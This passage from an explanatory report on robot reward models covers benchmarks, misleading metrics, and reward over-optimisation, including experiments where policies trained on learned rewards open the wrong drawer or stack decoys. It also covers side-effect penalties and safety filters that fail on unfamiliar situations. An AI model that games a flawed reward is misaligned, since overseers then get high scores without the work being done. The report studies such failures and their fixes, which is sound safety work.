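The web data used to train VLMs includes plenty of accidents and unsafe behaviour, but it rarely shows robots and rarely comes with a human judgment of what the robot should be penalised for. The experiment with written descriptions supports this, since GPT-5 could presumably explain what spilling is but didn't apply the concept reliably.

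Video may never make up for the lack of force and touch, but that lack doesn't seem to explain all of the models' errors. The lid hitting the bowl was visible on video, and the models still rewarded it. People also judge such failures accurately without force or touch, as an earlier section noted. That comparison is only partly convincing, because RoboArena's evaluators were in the room and could see and hear things that the recordings may have missed.

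Better uncertainty estimates could help a reward model avoid overconfident scores, but they probably wouldn't remove the need to collect dangerous failures. A false approval is a failure that the model scored as a success, so the rate of false approvals can't be estimated from successes alone. Uncertainty estimates could still help decide which attempts to show to a person.

**Robots should use rewards that a program can check.** An engineer could write a formal rule, for example that the cup must stay within ten degrees of upright until it touches the table. Such rules are easier to debug than learned rewards and need less data. Tian and colleagues agree that these rules are useful but doubt that anyone can write enough of them for an open-ended world. They expect future systems to combine rules with learned rewards.

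They want companies and laboratories to publish failures that already occur in normal operation, which would be cheaper and safer than causing new ones. They also call for supplementary simulated failures, more evaluation networks like RoboArena, and tests with detailed human labels.

### Attempts that only look successful

In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues released a large test of this kind, RRM-Bench-1K. It contains 1,117 videos of five kinds of robot carrying out 52 tasks, with up to three cameras filming each attempt. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures are real. Annotators marked each moment when the robot met one of the task's conditions or stopped meeting it, and software turned these marks into a progress score over time. This score fell at least once in more than half of the attempts.

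The benchmark includes four sets of videos in which the usual signs of success are misleading:

| What happens | What a good model should do |
|---|---|
| The robot makes the right motion without the effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper | Score it below an attempt that works |
| The robot moves the wrong object, uses the wrong place or skips a required step | Score it below an attempt that follows the instruction |
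| The robot achieves something and then undoes it | Lower the score at that moment |
| The camera doesn't show the decisive part | Decline to judge, or report more uncertainty |

The researchers tested 27 models: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose VLMs and one model built for making decisions.

The best reward models were good at choosing between whole attempts at a task. When several attempts differed in how much of the task they completed, the top three models gave the highest final score to the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time. Robometer, RoboReward and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol were also useful as filters, since the tenth of attempts they scored highest contained about twice the usual share of full successes.

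None of the models reliably detected when a robot lost progress. GPT-6.1 Sol did best overall, but its results depended on how the researchers prompted it. When it saw the whole video in order, it caught 24% of the losses, and 74% of the losses it reported were real. When it compared two moments at a time, it caught 36%, but only a third of the losses it reported were real. RoboReward-4B, the smaller version, caught 4%, partly because its 1-to-5 scale is too coarse to register small changes.

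General-purpose VLMs were much more likely to lower their scores when the robot dropped something than at other moments, but hardly more likely to do so when it put an object in the wrong place. A model has to check the instruction to tell that a book has been put on the wrong shelf. Robometer was among the most responsive to wrong placements, but it still missed at least half of them.

In one video, a robot putting books back knocks over the whole shelf after about 20 seconds, and its progress drops to zero. Of nine models plotted for this video, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two finished with higher scores than before the fall.

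More than a third of the single-camera views showed too little to judge the task fully, and nearly all the models did worse on these views. None of the models had a way to report that a view was insufficient. When a camera showed nothing relevant to the task, most of the models that compared two moments still reported progress. The same weakness let the simulated hand of 2017 earn approval from human judges for hovering in front of a ball. General-purpose VLMs might do better if their prompt offered "can't tell" as an answer, which would be easy to test.

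Adding camera views improved all five models that have a separate input for each camera. These models did better with three cameras, even when the main one had a poor view, than with a single good view. Another model, which received all the views as tiles in one picture, didn't improve.

### Why a clock gets a perfect score

Many papers on reward models report value-order correlation (VOC), which Ma and colleagues introduced with GVL. It measures how closely a model's scores follow the order of the frames in a successful video. The reasoning is that a successful robot gets closer to its goal over time, so a good model's scores should rise.

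But Liang, Lin and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the video and reports only how much time has passed. Its VOC was exactly 1.0, higher than any real model's, because the metric was comparing elapsed time with itself.

When models are scored by how well their output correlates with time, an accurate model can even score lower than one that only tracks elapsed time. Suppose a robot succeeds after fumbling once, and its true progress over five frames is 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. A model that gets every frame right scores 0.85, while one that only tracks elapsed time scores 1.0 despite missing the fumble.

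VOC made more sense for its original use with GVL, which receives the frames in random order and has to infer their order from the images. Most newer models receive the frames in sequence, so a high VOC may show only that their scores rise as the video plays.

The table compares some of the models on three measures. The last, F1, combines the share of falls a model detected with the share of its reports that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

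| Model | VOC | Ranking of final scores (Kendall's τ) | Detecting lost progress (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| GVL (with Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

VLAC-Cut, a reward model whose training included failures and recoveries, has the lowest VOC in the table but detects lost progress better than the other specialised models here. VOC also barely reflected an improvement in the Robometer experiments. Adding comparisons and failed attempts to the training data doubled the model's ranking score, from 0.31 to 0.64, but raised its VOC only from 0.93 to 0.94.

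The two general-purpose VLMs in the table also rank attempts better than any of the specialised models. This has changed quickly, since RoboReward could still beat much larger VLMs in early 2026. The study by Tian and colleagues used GPT-5, and a newer model would probably agree with people more often. It's unclear how much more, because RRM-Bench-1K compares models with annotators' records of what the robot achieved, not with people's preferences between attempts.

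### Progress and preferences

All these studies mostly measure agreement about how much of a task the robot completed. ReWiND and Robometer learn from a frame's position in a demonstration, and RoboReward learns grades that describe the final scene. RoboArena's human scores range from failure to success, though evaluators could also deduct marks for a clumsy or risky attempt.

The two coffee trips from the beginning of the report show what such training leaves out. One took ten seconds with the cup level, and the other took six seconds with the cup leaning. If both were used as demonstrations, the target for each would rise evenly from 0 to 1, so the model would learn that they are equally good. Speed and tilt were the only things the engineer's reward measured, but dividing by the length of the video removes the difference in speed, and the target doesn't include tilt.

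People disagree about how fast a robot should move, and the instruction usually doesn't mention it, so better video understanding alone won't fix this. Some of the missing information already exists. RoboArena's evaluators gave written reasons for their choices, where they could mention an unstable grasp or unsafe contact, and Torne and colleagues collect human comparisons on dimensions such as carefulness. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer also doesn't predict dangerous states, and they suggest adding a separate output for them, which would have to be trained on safety labels.

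For now, it would make sense to use a general reward model to judge whether the coffee arrived, and the user's own pushes and comparisons to learn how the cup should travel. Even for judging arrival, it is safer to use the model only to pick the best of several finished attempts than to train a policy on its score, because the policy can learn to produce attempts that the model overrates.

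## What happens when a robot is trained against a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more common, whether or not the scores are accurate. When the reward model scores a behaviour too highly and training keeps reinforcing it, researchers call the result over-optimisation.

Lee and colleagues give examples of scores that could start this process. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with the robot still holding a toy monkey above a towel. It gave only a 2 when the robot opened a drawer as instructed. A robot trained on such scores could learn to keep holding the monkey above the towel, and would get little reward for opening the drawer.

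### From text models to robots

Text models show the basic pattern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for people and trained other reward models on its preferences. As they optimised policies against the learned rewards, the gold score first rose and then fell. When they optimised by picking the best of several answers, the gold score followed a simple curve:

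gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on factors such as the size of the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5.

More preference data moves the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the safe KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the safe divergence therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Their experiments used text, where another model could supply the preferences. A physical robot that needs more than two minutes per comparison would take over four years to produce a million.

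A robot trained against a learned reward can earn higher scores without getting better at its task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained only on a vision-language model's scores for a nut-assembly task. Its scores kept rising, but it never completed the task. Measuring the success rate would have revealed this failure, but a problem is harder to notice when the success rate rises too.

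### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

The reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the arm had succeeded. Each training run took 5,040 attempts. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with a reward based on how far the middle drawer had opened, which the simulator measures exactly. They also tried RoboReward-8B and Robometer's published training recipe, which adds up progress scores and stops an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6.

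The policy began with 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-object failures. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on any of the three learned rewards made the arm more likely to open the right drawer, but it increased the chance of opening the wrong one by at least as much. Training on true completion raised only the success rate, as the 1.6-point change in wrong-drawer openings in the last row is within the margin of error.

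RoboReward's result is not very surprising. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues introduced Robometer, they trained a real arm with each model for up to 45 minutes. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer but only to 55% with RoboReward, which often gave top scores for picking up the wrong object. The drawer experiment shows that policies can exploit Robometer in the same way, although it had looked like the solution to this problem.

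The effect also carried over to hardware. Luo and colleagues copied the simulated policies onto a physical Franka arm, without further training, and set up a matching cabinet. Each row below covers 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

After training on Robometer, the real arm opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The Robometer policies' rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 points higher than the completion policies' rate, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The size of the effect is uncertain, but each of the three Robometer policies made this mistake more often than any of the three completion policies.

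### Why the usual checks passed

Robometer could separate successes from failures, and training a robot against it made the robot more successful. A developer would normally check both of these things.

The standard measure for the first check is the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. On attempts by the untrained drawer policy, Robometer got 0.850, which looks good. But of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts in which the arm opened neither drawer far enough, and these are easy to recognise:

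| Successes compared with | Share of failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-object failures | 17% | 0.539 |
| Other failures | 83% | 0.914 |
| All failures | 100% | 0.850 |

The overall figure is the weighted average of the other two (0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914). Robometer could barely distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one, but the many easy cases raised the average enough to hide this.

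The researchers then rescored stored videos with different instructions. Under "pick up the cup", every kind of drawer attempt scored close to zero. Under "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, compared with 0.60 for those that opened the top one. Robometer seems to identify the task as opening a drawer, but not which drawer to open.

Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of ways to score robot behaviour, explain that testing a reward model on ordinary attempts can mislead, because the model can agree with people on those attempts and still fail on the ones that training makes common. They wrote in September 2026 that researchers had measured this problem in language models but not yet in robots. The drawer experiment, published a month later, provides much of the missing measurement for robots.

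### Why success and failure rise together

The usual RLHF objective, which subtracts a coefficient b times the KL divergence from the average reward, has an exact solution. If p is the new probability of an attempt, p₀ its old probability and r its reward, then setting the derivative to zero (with the probabilities still adding up to 1) gives:

r − b × (log(p / p₀) + 1) = the same constant for every attempt

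Rearranging this gives:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / b)

A small b allows the policy to move far from where it began, so it means stronger optimisation.

Here is the formula applied to the drawer policy's starting shares, with invented scores and b = 0.5:

| | Old share | Score | exp(score / b) | Old share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.85 | 34% |
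| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.02 | 41% |

Dividing each product by their total, 2.51, gives the new shares. Wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 25%, even though successes score higher, because most other attempts score only 0.2. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score exceeds the average for all attempts, which is 0.38 in this example.

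Luo and colleagues saw the same pattern in individual attempts. For five Robometer training runs from a second starting policy, they compared attempts from the same random starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had opened neither drawer far enough before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

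With stronger optimisation, small differences in score at the top matter more. The next table uses the same starting shares but varies b and the score for wrong-object failures:

| b | Success (wrong object scores 0.75) | Wrong object (scores 0.75) | Success (wrong object scores 0.85) | Wrong object (scores 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 25% | 32% | 29% |
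| 0.1 | 66% | 33% | 42% | 57% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 9% | 91% |

If wrong-object failures score 0.85, slightly more than successes, the success rate first rises and then collapses, as true quality does in text models. If they score 0.75, very strong optimisation eventually removes them. Relying on this in practice would be unwise, because real scores vary within each outcome and strong optimisation favours the attempts with the highest scores. Among 20,992 attempts collected from the second starting policy and its later versions, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores were wrong-object failures.

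The formula only approximates a real training run, because it reweights attempts the policy already makes, while training can also produce new ones.

### Predicting the problem before training

The rule needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions. Their second task was to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target. The scores of those two outcomes should therefore be compared with each other, not with the average for all attempts.

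Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. The researchers therefore predicted that, with a decoy of nearly the same red as the target, wrong-object stacks would increase if the decoy was in the second position but not if it was in the first. They also predicted no increase with the decoy in the second position if training alternated between the near-red decoy and a blue one. Robometer's scores distinguished the blue decoy from the target much more clearly, and the position the policy learned to choose with one decoy carried over to the other.

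| Arrangement | Prediction | Wrong-object stacks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in second position | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the two safe arrangements, the success rate also rose above 80%, so training against the same reward model can work well or very badly depending on where the cubes are.

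This suggests a fairly quick test before training, in which a developer runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compares the average score of each group. The researchers used between 120 and 512 attempts. At the earlier estimate of 67 seconds per physical trial, 120 attempts would take a little over two hours, while the 5,040 in one training run would take almost four days.

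The test's predictions were correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of them before training. It would also have flagged the problem on the physical robot, where Robometer's average score was 0.59 for the starting policy's wrong-object failures, 0.34 for its successes and 0.10 for all its attempts. But the nine studies cover only two tasks. The test also requires someone to think of the failure in advance, and the starting policy has to make that mistake often enough to measure.

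### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without labels. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, rendered the video again, and scored it with Robometer. If the arm had opened the upper drawer, the new video showed that drawer in its original position, so the arm got no reward for moving it.

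On the starting policy's attempts, this cut the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 but lowered that of successes only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the repaired reward then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the policy stopped stacking the decoy altogether and succeeded 82% of the time. On the physical arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials.

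Rendering the video a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement in the reward came from moving the objects back. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. Nearly all successful attempts nudged another drawer a little, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair has serious limits. It needs a simulator that records the position of every object, so it can't correct the reward for a robot that learns in a real kitchen. Such a simulator can often also check directly whether the right drawer opened, which makes the repair most useful when there are too many tasks to write a check for each. The repair also depends on the instruction naming the relevant objects, and an instruction like "tidy the kitchen" doesn't name them.

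This method also hides side effects. If the arm opens the right drawer but knocks over a vase on the way, the new frames show the vase standing where it was, so the arm gets full credit even from a reward model that would have penalised the accident. Anyone using this method would need a separate penalty for damage.

### Other remedies

Gentler training doesn't solve the problem. With the second starting policy, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training. By the end, success had risen by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. Stopping early would have avoided some of the harm but given up most of the benefit.

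Training a reward model on more failures should help if they are the right kind. In simulation, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues found that adding failed attempts to Robometer's training data raised the average gap between its scores for successes and failures from 0.22 to 0.46, and policies trained on the improved rewards learned faster. Yet the finished Robometer was still easy to exploit, even though it had trained on many failures. It also trained on pairs of videos showing different tasks, but a model can probably tell most of these apart by the type of action alone. Luo and colleagues recommend adding videos in which a robot does the right action to the wrong object in the same scene. Liang, Lin and colleagues also want failures labelled by cause, such as a drop or a wrong placement.

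Another option is an ensemble, which combines several reward models and treats disagreement between them as a warning, for instance by using the lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles and other cautious scoring methods reduced over-optimisation in text models. Ensembles work best when the models make different mistakes. On the drawer task, RoboReward-8B's scores averaged 0.95 for both successes and wrong-object failures, compared with 0.79 across all attempts. An ensemble of RoboReward and Robometer would probably still reward opening the wrong drawer.

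Collecting new human labels throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did, looks more promising because the labels cover the behaviour that training has produced. PEBBLE, a later method that Wan and colleagues describe, also rescores the robot's stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so old attempts don't keep outdated scores.

The drawer study offers indirect evidence for this approach. Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled attempts, three quarters of them from policies at various stages of development, including some already optimised against learned rewards. Using the classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points from the second starting policy, nearly twice as much as Robometer did, with no increase in wrong-object failures. The labels came from the simulator and were collected before the final training runs, not during them.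 But a person could label 384 videos, and the result suggests that a modest number of well-chosen labels can improve training substantially. However, this classifier works for only one task, so it lacks the main advantage of a general reward model.

### Is it safer to use the reward only for selection?

A developer could also leave the policy unchanged and use the reward model only to choose among its attempts. Wan and colleagues argue that the reward model's errors matter less in this case, because the policy produced the attempts without access to the score. Liang, Lin and colleagues similarly conclude that a reward model must be more accurate the harder a policy optimises against it.

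Selection still favours overrated attempts, though. Suppose a developer wants recordings for a robot to imitate and keeps the best-scoring of every four attempts by the drawer policy. With the invented scores of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2, about 53% of the chosen recordings would be successes and 25% would be wrong-object failures. That is a higher share of successes than in the example with b = 0.5, but the same share of wrong-object failures. The advantage of selecting recordings is that a person can review them before the robot learns from them.

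A robot can also make the selection before it moves. In *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a fixed policy proposes several short action sequences, and the robot carries out the one that a small scoring network rates highest. The network learns from the same policy's past successes and failures. Training gives more weight to moments when the proposals differ most, such as just before a grasp, because the choice matters little when they are nearly identical. Across two simulated benchmarks and a real Franka arm, the method raised success by up to 13.6% over using the policy's first proposal.

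This design avoids two of the problems in the drawer experiment. The scoring network learns from whether the requested task succeeded, so opening the wrong drawer would count as a failure, and the policy never changes to suit the network's scores. Leaving the policy unchanged isn't enough unless the scoring network also learns from task success. In another of their experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the network that produces the arm's motions and used Robometer's scores to train only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise patterns as the motion network's starting point. In one run, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

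## How can a robot learn to avoid harm that cannot be undone?

A robot arm that opens the wrong drawer can close it again. If it knocks a spoon off the table, it probably can't reach the floor, but a person can pick the spoon up in seconds. Researchers call this state irreversible because the robot can't undo it without help, even though the harm is trivial. Replacing a smashed cup or a laptop soaked in coffee takes time and money, and a scald can leave a permanent scar.

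The robot's own ability to recover is a poor guide to how much harm it has done. A robot that pours coffee into a laptop can still return to the counter and fetch another cup, so a test of whether it can keep working would not reveal the damage. An irreversible change can also be what the person asked for. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

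### Why trial and error is too slow

A robot trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learns that an action is bad by trying it. That is acceptable when the robot drops a spoon, but not when it scalds someone. Even checking that a finished policy is safe takes a very large number of attempts.

Suppose a policy causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. The chance that it completes n attempts without harm is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below 1 in 1,000, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without harm. At five minutes each, these take 250 hours. If one attempt causes harm, the developer needs about 4,700 attempts in total.

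A rate of 1 in 1,000 is still far too high for serious harm. An arm that makes ten coffee trips a day would scald someone every 100 days on average. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million attempts, or more than 28 years of continuous operation. If the developer then trains the policy further, the old attempts provide little evidence about the updated policy.

### Knowing when to call for help

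Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, studied the mildest kind of harm. They wanted a robot to practise alone for long periods and call a person only when it was stuck. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to estimate the probability that the robot can still return to its starting conditions. When that probability falls below 50%, the robot asks for help. The person puts everything back and labels the recording made since the previous reset.

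Once a peg has fallen off the table, every later moment is irreversible too, so the person doesn't have to label every moment. The software asks whether the robot can still recover at the middle of the recording, then asks the same about the middle of whichever half contains the change from recoverable to irreversible, and so on. For a recording with 100,000 moments, 17 answers are enough.

PAINT also teaches the robot to avoid getting stuck. An action that leads to an irreversible state earns slightly less than the lowest reward the task can give. A stuck robot stays stuck, so it would go on earning that amount forever, and the total value of the action is:

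value = (lowest reward − ε) / (1 − γ)

Here ε is a small positive number, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the lowest reward is 0, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the value is −10, while a robot that never gets stuck can't score below 0.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks:

| Task | Irreversible state | Requests for help | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
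| Put a mug in a goal position | Mug outside the marked area | 80 | 1,021 |
| Insert a peg | Peg off the table | 124 | 2,083 |
| Run at a set speed | Robot on its back | About 750 | 8,748 |

In the first two tasks, the robot asked for help about once every 25,000 steps, and the method needed up to 15 times fewer interventions than earlier methods. Earlier safety methods would have required a label for each of the 3 million steps in the running task.

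PAINT can only recognise irreversible states like those the robot has already been in, so the robot has to make mistakes to learn. That is acceptable when the mistakes are a hundred dropped pegs, but not when they injure people. If a dangerous state first appears late in training, the classifier may judge it recoverable and delay the call for help. The method also gave every irreversible state the same penalty.

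In a fourth task, a maze with trenches, the robot moved at random once it judged it was stuck, to collect more examples of stuck states. This helped it learn, but a real arm that has just knocked over hot coffee shouldn't start moving at random. The maze classifier also marked nearly everything except the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the robot could have left. Xie and colleagues point out that this usefully narrowed the search, but in a home the same tendency could make a robot avoid most of the kitchen.

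### Learning from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimates whether actions are reversible without any human labels. A neural network receives two moments from the same recording in shuffled order and learns to predict which came first. In recordings of a kitchen, a broken cup never becomes whole again, but a cup is on the counter about as often after being in the air as before. An action is probably irreversible if the situation before it almost never returns afterwards.

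The researchers proved that this estimate is always at least half the true probability of getting back. An estimate of 0.02 therefore means the robot has at most a 4% chance of returning. But the result holds only for the policy that produced the recordings, unless that policy sometimes tries every available action. For example, a robot that has never picked anything up off the floor will treat dropping a spoon as irreversible.

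A robot can use its estimate of how reversible an action is as a penalty during training or as a veto. With the veto, it keeps drawing actions from its policy until one is reversible enough. Grinsztajn and colleagues applied the veto to a simulated cart that had to balance a pole. Even when the policy chose actions at random, the cart seemed able to balance the pole indefinitely in a test of up to 50,000 steps. The better of two ordinary reinforcement learning methods reached 2,801 steps. The estimator had learned from random attempts that lasted 20 steps on average.

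In another simulation, an agent had to cross a garden where every step on the grass spoiled it. With the veto, the agent learned to reach the goal without ever stepping on the grass during training, though it learned more slowly. However, the estimator had already learned from a random policy's attempts, which must have spoiled some grass.

*Learning to Undo* (2025), a paper on a rival method, criticises the approach because it compares only moments close together in time and so can miss slow ways of undoing an action. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, one push took at least 17 moves to reverse. The paper also objects to using one threshold for a whole environment, because some situations call for more caution than others. When Xie and colleagues gave the approach a rule for requesting resets, it needed many more resets than PAINT on the mug and peg tasks.

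The order of events also doesn't show what people value. Stirring milk into coffee is as irreversible as spilling the coffee on a laptop, so a robot that avoided every irreversible action would be useless in a kitchen.

### Penalising lost options

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty that grows with the number of possibilities an action removes. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the states the robot can reach now with those it could have reached by doing nothing:

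penalty = average over all states of max(reachability after doing nothing − reachability now, 0)

In the simplest version, reachability is 1 if the robot can get to a state and 0 if it can't. Three vases that can each be whole or broken have eight possible arrangements. Breaking one vase leaves four of them reachable, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. Breaking a second makes two more unreachable and adds 0.25 to the penalty. The training procedure multiplies the penalty by a coefficient and subtracts the result from the task reward. With a suitable coefficient, a robot would give up a little task reward to walk around a vase but would still break eggs to make an omelette.

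A simpler penalty depends only on whether the robot can return to the comparison state. It reaches its maximum when the robot breaks the first vase, so the robot has no reason to avoid breaking the others. Krakovna and colleagues showed the same problem in a small grid world where an agent had to push a box out of its way. Under the simpler penalty, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it got stuck. Under relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

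The vase example also shows a weakness of taking a plain average. By the tenth vase, the extra penalty is below 0.001, though the owner may care about that vase as much as the first. An injury would also count as just one more change to the state. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight and learning the weights from human feedback. Doing so would bring back the difficulties of reward learning described in earlier sections.

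The choice of comparison state matters as well:

| Comparison | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that nobody can eat it |
| What would have happened if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from the belt, collects the reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| What would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these problems occurred in the tests |

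The last comparison still fails when doing nothing is dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a car on a winding road would crash if the driver did nothing. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so spilling it while driving adds no penalty. A robot arm whose gripper opens when it loses power has a similar problem, because a cup it was holding would have fallen anyway.

These experiments used tiny grid worlds, where a computer can work out which states the agent can reach from each state. A kitchen with 20 objects that could each be in 100 places has 10⁴⁰ arrangements, far too many for this calculation. The measure is useful for thinking about side effects, but a practical version would have to rely on a small sample of states.

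### Stepping in before it is too late

A safety filter checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any that would make failure unavoidable. It has to act before the failure is visible. For example, if a robot arm yanks a bag of sweets up by its closed end, it may be too late to stop the sweets from spilling even while they are still in the bag.

Engineers calculate this point with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. They start with a margin, a number that is negative once a failure has happened, and find the value of each situation:

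value = the smaller of (the margin now) and (the value of the best situation the robot can reach next)

| Situation | Margin now | Best next situation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup upright | 3 | Cup upright | 3 |
| Cup wobbling | 2 | Cup upright | 2 |
| Cup past its tipping point | 1 | Coffee spilled | −1 |
| Coffee spilled | −1 | Coffee spilled | −1 |

In the third row, nothing has spilled, but the value is already negative because no action can prevent a spill. The filter keeps the policy's action as long as the value of the next situation stays above a small threshold. Otherwise, it switches to the action with the highest value.

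Traditionally, this required equations for how everything moves and a hand-written definition of failure. Both are feasible for a collision but not for a bag of loose sweets. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter learned from camera images instead. The researchers trained a world model on 1,300 recordings of a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. In 1,000 of these the arm moved randomly, in 150 a person picked the bag up safely, and in 150 a person spilled some. The researchers labelled the images that showed a spill and used those labels to train a classifier for the margin. The filter then learned its values and rescue actions inside the world model, without spilling any more real sweets.

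To test the filter, they needed a policy that was bad in a repeatable way, so they trained one on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter didn't interfere with a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without it.

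In a simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter raised the rate of safe successes from 64% to 80% and cut the rate of knocked-over blocks from 36% to 20%. In one recording, the filter predicted at step 14 that the blocks would fall, and they had fallen by step 28.

A 20% failure rate is much too high for anything that could hurt someone. The method also needs examples of the harm it should prevent, and while researchers can easily collect 150 examples of spilled bags of sweets, they can't collect 150 examples of people being scalded. The filter protects only against the kinds of failure people have labelled, and adding another kind means recalculating the values.

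The filter worked on Skittles bags in new colours and on a table covered with a black cloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the filter recognised the M&M's bags but that its world model had learned how the less stiff Skittles bags move.

A world model that lacks relevant experience can make a safety filter too cautious or too permissive. In a driving simulation whose training data contained no right turns, the filter of Nakamura and colleagues treated a crash as unavoidable if only a right turn would prevent it. Being too permissive is more dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model's training data had no examples of it entering one of two forbidden areas. The model predicted that a car driving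 into that area would jump to a safe place, so a filter that trusted the prediction would have allowed it to enter.

Their solution trains several networks to predict what happens next and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure, so the filter steers away from actions whose results it can't predict. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes another approach, in which the filter compares the model's recent predictions with what the sensors then observed and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. (A later section covers how robots recognise unfamiliar situations.)

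### How much does caution cost?

A filter that refused every action would prevent nearly all the harm a policy could do, but it would also stop the robot from completing its task. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured this effect in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The block's position varied, and only the camera images showed where it was. When a filter refused an action, the ball braked.

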